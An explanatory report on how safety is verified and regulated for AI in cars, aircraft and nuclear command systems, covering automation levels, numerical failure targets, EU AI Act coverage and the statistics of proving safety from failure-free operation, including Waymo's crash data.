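# Verification and safety standards for AI in vehicles, nuclear command and other high-consequence systems

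## What a high-consequence system is and why ordinary software testing is not enough

A high-consequence system is one whose failure can kill people or cause other severe, irreversible harm. Examples include road vehicles, aircraft, power reactors and the networks governments use to control nuclear weapons. For most of these systems' history, engineers built their software from rules that one programmer wrote and another could read. Many cars now rely on software that developers trained on recorded driving, and military contractors are developing similar software to distinguish real missile launches from false ones. Engineers and regulators have to decide what evidence would justify trusting such software with lives, and the methods that suffice for a spam filter do not provide enough.

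Checking a high-consequence system involves both verification and validation. Verification is checking that the system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that those requirements, and the system built to them, are right for real use. Suppose a car is required to brake for pedestrians on marked crossings, but its requirements don't cover pedestrians elsewhere. The car could pass a thousand track tests of that requirement and still hit someone who crosses in the middle of the block. Something close to this happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the software's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

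A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car's failure to detect a cyclist at dusk. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. It helps to consider likelihood and severity separately. A system that causes one death a year has the same expected death toll as one with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people, but few governments would regulate them alike.

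The last general term is "learned component", which means a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. It is typically a neural network, a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The result is a file of numbers that works well on the examples, and that developers hope will also work well in the real world.

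### AI in vehicles

The common vocabulary for road vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its basic unit is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed and responding to traffic. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains that this task excludes strategic effort, such as deciding where to go. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole dynamic driving task while switched on. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times) it is designed for. SAE sorts vehicle features into six levels.

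| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over without warning |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task inside its ODD | May stop watching, but must take over when the system requests it |
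| 4 | Performs the whole task inside its ODD and deals with its own failures | Nothing, inside the ODD |
| 5 | The same, with no ODD limits | Nothing |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, because only systems at Level 3 or above count as an ADS. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, places a traffic-jam assistant that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance at Level 2, with the driver watching the whole time, even though it can feel like self-driving. The levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the system, not how well the system drives, so a Level 4 shuttle may drive worse than a Level 2 car with an attentive owner. The wording may change, because the joint international edition, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

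In ordinary new cars, learned components mostly support a human driver, who stays responsible. They detect lane markings, vehicles and people in camera images for emergency braking, cruise control and lane centring. Level 3 systems remain a niche. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for one in December 2021, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Robotaxis operate at Level 4. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities, and Baidu runs a similar service in China. In these vehicles, learned components detect other road users, predict their movements and help choose the car's path. Some developers keep hand-written rules around the learned components, while others, including Tesla and Wayve, train one large network to handle most of the processing from camera image to steering command.

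### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures through which leaders learn of attacks and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The American system serves an arsenal of more than 3,700 weapons and includes over 250 separate programmes and pieces of equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a think tank's report on a workshop of nuclear and AI specialists. It must meet two demands, which practitioners shorten to "always/never": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Its five functions are monitoring the situation and warning of attack, planning, supporting leaders' decisions, managing the forces, and sending them orders.

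*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces automation in early warning to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data, and to the satellites of the 1970s, which automatically detected the infrared signature of missile plumes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that rule-based AI now combines data from several command centres for early warning, and that the United States is probably exploring machine learning as well. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators assessing each potential threat. It also describes a project at the contractor Northrop Grumman, under way in 2024, to reduce false missile tracks using machine-learning software that assesses an object's speed, shape and altitude.

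Analysts disagree about how much AI is already in NC3. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). That is hard to reconcile with the Federation's account, published three months earlier, of AI already being used in early warning. Part of the disagreement is probably over definitions, since decades-old fusion software counts as AI under one definition but not another. Outsiders can't resolve the rest because of the secrecy around these systems.

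More is known about the plans. Hays expects the most promising uses to be combining radar, satellite and intelligence data, rerouting messages around jammed or damaged links, and supporting decisions with tools that model how a crisis might escalate and identify options a staff might miss. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that in missile defence, a neighbouring field, the Pentagon has requested software that would merge live video, radar, satellite imagery and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Adoption in NC3 itself is slower. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some progress continues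 in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity.

As of November 2026, no nuclear-armed state had publicly given an AI system the authority to launch. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published that month by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, observed that governments had found the idea easy to disavow but had made no formal commitment to renounce it. The United States, Britain, France and China have made political statements in favour of human control, but Russia, the other long-established nuclear power, has not. Russia inherited a semi-automatic Soviet system called Perimeter, which was meant to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, although by most accounts human officers remained part of the chain.

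AI can influence a nuclear launch decision even when humans keep launch authority. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, General Shanahan (2026) argues that the gravest risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and forces them to act faster. The label "high-consequence" therefore applies to particular functions rather than to everything in a nuclear headquarters. Participants in the Federation's workshop considered logistics and predictive maintenance low-risk, but worried far more about outputs that feed rapid decisions before anyone has time to check them.

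### What changes when errors are costly

A mail filter, like the AI in many high-consequence systems, is usually a learned component. If it sends an invitation to the junk folder, the recipient can retrieve it. But nobody can reverse a fatal collision, and after a failure in nuclear command even recovery is uncertain. Shanahan writes that for some failures "there may not be a second chance."

Companies can release much ordinary software with limited testing because mistakes usually do little harm and can be patched after users complain. Carmakers can do some of this now that many cars download updates, but the repair comes after the crash that exposed the fault. This approach is almost unusable in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Many components still rely on analogue technology, and only a nuclear attack would fully test the system, which the people needed to repair it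 might not survive.

Average accuracy is also less informative for a high-consequence system. It works well enough for a mail filter, because one misfiled message does about as much harm as another. A car's average mostly reflects uneventful driving in decent weather, so a vision component that handled every ordinary scene but failed whenever a lorry lay on its side across the road would score very well and still kill people. For a high-consequence function, the worst plausible case matters more than the mean, and the worst cases appear least often in test data.

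High-consequence systems can also harm people who never chose to use them. Someone who dislikes a mail filter can switch to another, but a pedestrian doesn't choose the software in an approaching car, and a mistaken nuclear exchange would kill citizens of countries that have no nuclear weapons and no say in their use. Custom

 complaints therefore can't be relied on to correct faults as they are in consumer software, which is one reason governments require licences and approvals.

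Then there is the sheer number of decisions. Take an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Someone who receives 50 messages a day would see the filter slip about once every 200 days, which is tolerable. Now give the same error rate to a controller that decides ten times a second. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so it errs 3.6 times an hour:

10 decisions per second × 3,600 seconds × 1/10,000 = 3.6 errors per hour

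Reducing errors to one in 10,000 hours would require an error rate of 1 in 360 million decisions. Regulators separately set numerical targets for how rare errors should be.

Most single errors do no harm, because the next decision, a tenth of a second later, corrects them. But errors cluster, because whatever confuses the software in one camera frame is usually still there in the next. The same average could therefore mean one unbroken run of 36 wrong decisions every ten hours. That run lasts 3.6 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 100 metres.

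Engineers can measure a vehicle's error rate by counting errors on the road, but in nuclear warning there are almost no events to count. Sensors process data all the time, but leaders have hardly ever faced a decision on nuclear use. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false.

### Why learned components are hard to verify

Conventional software has an explicit structure that testers can use. An engineer writes a requirement, a programmer writes code to meet it, and a reviewer can trace each line back to its purpose. The program's if/then branches divide all possible inputs into groups, and the program handles the inputs within each group the same way. A tester can therefore try a few cases from each group, concentrate on the boundaries between groups, and measure what share of the lines and branches the tests have run. These methods do not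 prove the program correct, but they find many faults and show which code has not been tested.

A learned component lacks most of these aids to testing. Developers train a network to recognize pedestrians because nobody can write down rules for which patches of pixels show one. The training examples then stand in for the specification, so anything missing from them is missing from the specification too. No weight in the network corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check. Code coverage is also nearly meaningless, since almost any single image runs through all of the code. Even specialists often cannot explain a wrong output, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, so a failed test may not point to a cause.

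A machine-learning model often performs worse when conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift. Changes too small for a person to notice can also alter its output, and an adversary can search for such changes. Testing every input is impossible. The number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody has a usable description of the rest.

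Rule-based software has also failed in unfamiliar conditions. In October 1960, computers at the American early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack when the moon rose over Norway. Engineers could identify the mistake, an echo from far beyond the range of any missile, and write a rule against it. With a learned component, they can add more examples of moonrises to the training data and test whether the fault has gone, but this gives them weaker grounds for believing it is fixed. Nuclear safety reviews have relied on the assumption that governments can adequately test the technology they adopt. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* raises the same worry about these reviews, warning that the assumption may no longer be valid with AI.

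Adding training data to fix one failure can cause others. A programmer who repairs a conventional fault edits a few lines, studies what those lines affect and reruns the tests. Retraining can change every weight in the network. The new version may cope with the overturned lorry but handle motorcycles at dusk less well, and developers cannot detect this by comparing the old and new weights. They therefore have to repeat far more of their testing after each change than they would with conventional code. Ten million kilometres of safe driving with last month's network are evidence that its replacement is safe only to the extent that the two networks are alike, which is hard to measure.

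## How the required level of safety is set

Whether ten million kilometres of safe driving is enough evidence depends on how safe the car has to be. No machine is perfectly safe, so regulators and engineers decide how often each kind of failure may happen, and they allow fewer failures where each would do more harm. In most industries the limit is a number, such as one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of use. For self-driving cars, regulators have mostly set the standard by comparison with a human driver.

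### From severity to a number

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one of the most explicit methods. In its guide for makers of large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, it grades failures by how severe their effects are and sets a maximum frequency for each grade.

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
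| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

These are averages over the working life of every aircraft of one type. Suppose airlines fly 2,000 aircraft of a type for 60,000 hours each, or 120 million hours in total. A failure that occurs at the maximum rate allowed for catastrophic failures would then have about an 11% chance of happening at least once. The limit therefore roughly matches the verbal standard it is based on, that such a failure is "not anticipated to occur" in the life of the whole fleet.

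The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident statistics. By the account of the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems caused about a tenth of accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted to improve on that and chose an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and gave each an equal share:

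1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The 100 is a round guess. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would miss the overall objective tenfold.

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems. It applies to safety functions, specific protective actions such as closing a valve when pressure rises too far. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, separates what a function must do from how likely it must be to do it, and notes that engineers may derive the required probability from a risk assessment. The standard sorts these probabilities into four integrity levels.

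| Integrity level | Function in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

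Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and a burst would probably kill a worker. If the operator will accept one burst in 20,000 years, the whole chain from pressure sensor to valve may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it at level 3. For functions in frequent use, designers add up the hourly failure rates of all the components and keep the total under the limit, according to a guide from the equipment maker Schneider Electric.

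Carmakers follow a related standard, ISO 26262, which scores each hazardous event on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from no injuries to probable death. Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and the highest score means more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability measures how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, and the highest score means fewer than nine in ten drivers would manage it. The highest score on all three gives grade D, the strictest. Each step down on any scale lowers the grade by one, through C, B and A to ordinary quality control. Steering that locks at motorway speed would get a D. If it could lock only in conditions that make up less than 1% of driving, it would get a B.

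Carmakers have long been able to argue that a fault is controllable, and so deserves a lower grade, because an attentive driver would notice it and brake. A Level 4 car has no such driver, so more of its failures get strict grades.

These failure rates mostly describe parts that break, which is a serious limitation for learned components. A vision network can mistake an overturned lorry for open road while its chips and code work exactly as built. The ISO 26262 target at grade D is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, and a car could meet it with a network that misreads the road every day. The FAA likewise classes mistakes in requirements, design and implementation as errors rather than failures. It handles them through "development assurance", a planned set of checks that becomes more demanding as the possible harm grows. For software, a target of one in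 a billion has therefore usually meant following a stricter development process without measuring the failure rate.

### Dividing a target among components

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to connect a safety target for a whole system to the system's parts. They trace the chains of failures that lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. One of the main tools is the fault tree, which starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes.

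A car might be allowed to fail to brake for an obstacle at most once in 10 million hours. It fails if the brakes fail, the computer fails, or the sensors miss the obstacle. Because any one of these is enough, the engineer adds their probabilities. This very slightly overestimates the risk, since two could happen at once. The car has a camera and a radar, and either can detect the obstacle alone. The sensors miss it only when both fail, so the engineer multiplies the probabilities of those two failures.

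| Failure | Chance in any one hour |
|---|---|
| Brakes fail | 2 in 100 million |
| Computer fails | 3 in 100 million |
| Camera fails (1 in 10,000) and radar fails (1 in 2,000) | 5 in 100 million |
| **Car fails to brake** | **10 in 100 million, or 1 in 10 million** |

Fairly ordinary sensors can meet the target because their failure probabilities multiply. If one sensor fails every 10,000 hours and another every 2,000, both fail together once in 20 million hours. This holds only if their failures are independent.

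Suppose one camera failure in 100 comes from something that also blinds the radar, such as ice across the front of the car. Both sensors then fail together about once in a million hours. The rate of these common-cause failures alone is ten times the target for the entire car. A better radar would hardly help, because the ice would cover that one too. Even if the radar never failed for any other reason, the sensors would stay within their share of the target only if fewer than one camera failure in 2,000 had a cause that also blinded the radar.

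It is harder to show that learned components fail independently. Two networks trained on recordings from the same fleet lack the same rare examples, so both may miss an overturned lorry even though one processes camera images and the other radar signals. Measuring how often they fail together would require many examples of failures that almost never happen. The FAA limits how far manufacturers can rely on multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components. It treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer shows that they are independent, and it does not normally accept a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. It also generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is "extremely improbable".

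An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from a first failure to its possible outcomes. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, sketch one for nuclear command, in which an AI system reports a threat that does not exist. Backup systems may correct the report, or operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, the false report shapes recommendations for a strike. Multiplying the probabilities along that branch gives the risk from this starting point, and adding the risks from all starting points gives the total. The method has the same weakness here as in the car, because operators who check the report on a screen fed by the same faulty software are not an independent safeguard. Saltini and Pan accept that these techniques handle human and organisational factors poorly.

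### Reactors and warheads

American regulators licensed nuclear power plants for years without putting a number on the risk. Hossein Nourbakhsh's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a standard reactor until a 1975 study. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC's advisory committee drafted trial goals, and the commission adopted a policy in 1986. The policy's best-known goal is to keep the chance of a large release of radioactive material under 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation.

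The NRC never settled what "large" meant in that guideline. In 1993 its staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the commission ended the work. The 1986 policy statement still contains the original figure, but for existing plants the NRC now mainly uses two other measures. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000. The commission uses its numerical objectives as benchmarks for judging whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. It decided not to make them licensing requirements because the calculations were too uncertain.

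Under the health goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. The nuclear industry's guidance for new designs puts this limit at 1 in 2 million per year. The advisory committee had wanted to count a big accident more heavily than many small ones with the same total death toll. Its 1980 draft raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so one accident that killed 1,000 people would count about as much as 4,000 accidents that each killed one person. The final goals set no limit on land contamination, although the NRC's staff later cited Chernobyl as evidence of how much it can matter.

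The U.S. Department of Defense lists two criteria for nuclear warheads, both dating from 1968. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike or a fire on a ship, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. For an arsenal of 3,700 weapons, the lifetime limit amounts to a combined chance of about 1 in 270,000. Converting the accident limit into a yearly risk requires knowing how often accidents happen.

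Nobody could confirm such figures by counting detonations, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. Weapon designers base the case for safety mainly on physical features, such as barriers that keep electrical energy away from the detonators and parts that a fire disables before it can set off the weapon. They can do this because a warhead is a fixed object with fairly few ways to go off.

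Both criteria apply only before the weapon receives its enabling signals. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning, those signals are genuine, and a warhead that then explodes is working as designed. So the strictest published numbers in the nuclear field do not cover the decisions that AI in warning and planning would influence. Saltini and Pan want governments to set a target for these decisions too, and suggest keeping the risk of accidental launch under 1 in 10 million per year.

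### The human driver as a benchmark

Driving has no clear list of failure conditions like an aircraft's, and many of the worst mistakes are misjudgements made without any equipment fault. But regulators can compare automated driving with human driving.

One criterion, called positive risk balance, is that automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing in 2017. The bar is not very high by the standards of other industries. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, or roughly one every 3 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. That average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so an automated car could beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Total deaths could also fall while the danger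 to some groups, such as cyclists, increased. The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a car only slightly safer than the average driver would already save lives that would be lost while waiting for a better one.

UN Regulation 185, the United Nations rule for driverless vehicles, sets a more demanding standard, requiring an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison. But no country records crashes by competent and careful drivers separately, so the comparison can't rely on crash statistics, and someone has to define what counts as a competent and careful driver.

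One way to set the required level of safety is to compare the system with a reference driver, which is a mathematical model of a good driver. Engineers run the model through a scenario and require the system to avoid every crash that the model avoids. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, includes such a model for a car cutting in from the next lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h the car covers 19 metres in that time, so some very late cut-ins count as unavoidable. This method gives a clear pass mark, but only for manoeuvres that engineers have modelled. A machine may also fail in situations that no human would find difficult.

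The other way is to list the behaviours expected of a good driver, such as keeping a safe distance or slowing down where parked cars hide the pavement, and check that the system shows them. Testers can do this without agreeing on reaction times, but the list may be incomplete. For example, the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg would have passed a test based on a list that covered pedestrians only at crossings.

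In May 2026 Britain proposed explanatory text in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Vehicle manufacturers would have to explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" standard, taking national differences into account, and could base it on a reference driver or on behaviours. Allowing either method is probably realistic, because neither covers all of driving. But it leaves much of the definition to the company under assessment, and two cars could meet the same clause with evidence that an authority can't easily compare.

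### How EU law sorts uses of AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sets stricter requirements where the stakes are higher, but it doesn't specify failure rates. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, allow for human oversight and meet other requirements. A lighter tier requires transparency, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act places few requirements on most other software, including spam filters.

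A system can be high-risk because its use is listed, as with safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment. Amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarify that a part counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health or safety, but software used purely for convenience or performance does not.

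Software that steers a car fits that description, yet most of the Act does not apply to it directly. Cars and aircraft are on a separate list of products with their own approval laws, and the European Parliament and Council added machinery to that list in July 2026. For these products, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. AI that manages the traffic lights at a junction can therefore fall under the Act's requirements, while vehicle law covers the AI driving a car through it.

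The Act does not cover nuclear command. It exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", an exemption that a post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, quotes and criticizes. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, so in practice this concerns French systems. Because of the word "exclusively", a supplier's program that analyses satellite images for both a defence ministry and a civilian agency is not exempt in its civilian use. The post predicts disputes over where national security ends and ordinary public security begins.

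The EU AI Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the clauses linking it to vehicle and aviation law since 27 July 2026. The July amendments postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives European standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance. Most systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so developers who retrain a network every few weeks will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

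## How much failure-free operation would prove a system safe

A regulator can check a system against a limit on failures by running it and counting them, provided the failures happen often. When failures are rare, a system can run for years without one and still be far more dangerous than the limit allows.

### The basic formula

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour, and a failure in one hour has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through t hours without any failure is

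e^(−r × t)

where e is about 2.718. A machine that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 90% chance of running for 100 hours without trouble, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. Its chance of a clean run of 3,000 hours is only 5%. If a new machine manages 3,000 hours, an engineer can reject, with 95% confidence, the idea that it fails once in 1,000 hours or more often.

In general, to have confidence C that the failure rate is below r, the engineer needs a run so long that a system failing at rate r would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−r × t) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives

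t = −ln(1 − C) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3, so the clean run must last three times the average interval between failures at the limit. At 99% it must last 4.6 times that interval.

For the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, the formula gives 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need 340 years. Showing that a system meets Saltini and Pan's suggested limit on accidental nuclear launch, 1 in 10 million per year, would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. Few systems could accumulate that time in parallel, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

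Here, 95% confidence means that a system right at the limit would have failed during the test 95 times out of 100. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the system is safe. The formula assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout. One failure lengthens the required test to 4.7 times the average interval, and a second lengthens it to 6.3 times.

### How many miles a car would need

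*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least that safe, its developer would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

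That figure is a minimum, because it applies only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, since an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths. They also calculated that if a car really is 20% safer than human drivers, its developer would have to drive it 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it is safer. At 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%.

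| Question | Miles needed, counting deaths | Counting reported injuries | Counting reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate no worse than the human one, if no such event occurs? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is a car that is truly 20% safer than humans in fact safer? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

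The safer a car is than human drivers, the fewer miles it needs to show it, as Waymo noted in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). A car that prevented 80% of deaths would have a better than 80% chance of showing that it was safer than humans after about 580 million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could cover that distance in under three years, while 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

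Within days of the RAND study, safety engineer Bishop (2016) responded in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* by proposing to count crashes instead of deaths. He pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which keep most crashes from killing anyone, so cars that crash less should cause fewer deaths. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough.

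Crash counts can stand in for deaths only if a machine's crashes turn deadly about as often as a human's. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. A crash count would record one event whether or not the car had dragged her. Crash counts are a reasonable substitute when the impact itself causes the harm, but a poor one when the harm comes from mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

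### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Aerospace engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the early 1990s, considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

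Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined a possible shortcut called a reliability-growth model. Developers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, and repeat. They then extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining fault appears less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

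Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, could reach the same standard in 16 days of testing. In principle, this could suit software that makes rare decisions. But the test inputs have to resemble real ones, and someone has to know the right answer to each. They also expected such slow systems to need much longer than a tenth of a second per test.

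Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown failure rate and updates them as evidence arrives. In their analysis, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Good evidence about the next billion hours would therefore take at least a billion hours to collect. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Software may still be extremely reliable, but testing alone can't establish that in advance.

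### Combining mileage with earlier evidence

Engineers usually have some opinion of a car's safety before it goes on the road. For example, they may have thoroughly checked a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to combine such evidence with mileage.

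An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve, which adds assumptions they can't defend. When a test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues start from a more limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". They consider every set of starting probabilities that fits the statement and use the one that gives the least favourable answer.

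For a test without deaths, the least favourable case puts the remaining 10% on a car that is only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to expose. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.11. A run of n miles without a death multiplies them by

e^((p − q) × n)

where p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and q is a hundredth of that. Setting this equal to 2.11 gives n = 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

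The saving comes entirely from the starting belief. With 10% initial confidence instead of 90%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, so a regulator who doubts the developer's 90% has no reason to accept 69 million. The developer must also start out 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, which is a very strong belief to hold about a car that depends on learned components. The 69 million miles then only make the developer 95% sure that the car is no worse than a human. Under this method, no amount of driving without deaths can support a claim better than the original goal.

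A death changes the calculation a great deal. After one death, showing that the car is about 2.6 times safer than human drivers would take 3.9 billion miles, even with the favourable 90% belief. A standard Bayesian calculation with a flat starting curve gives 1.2 billion miles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) later extended the approach to tests whose results depend on one another, which matters because software errors tend to cluster.

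### Waymo's record

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage for a serious comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

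| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are approximate. They are calculated from the crash counts and assume the human benchmark is exact, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the comparison. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because Waymo's figures imply only three such crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58.

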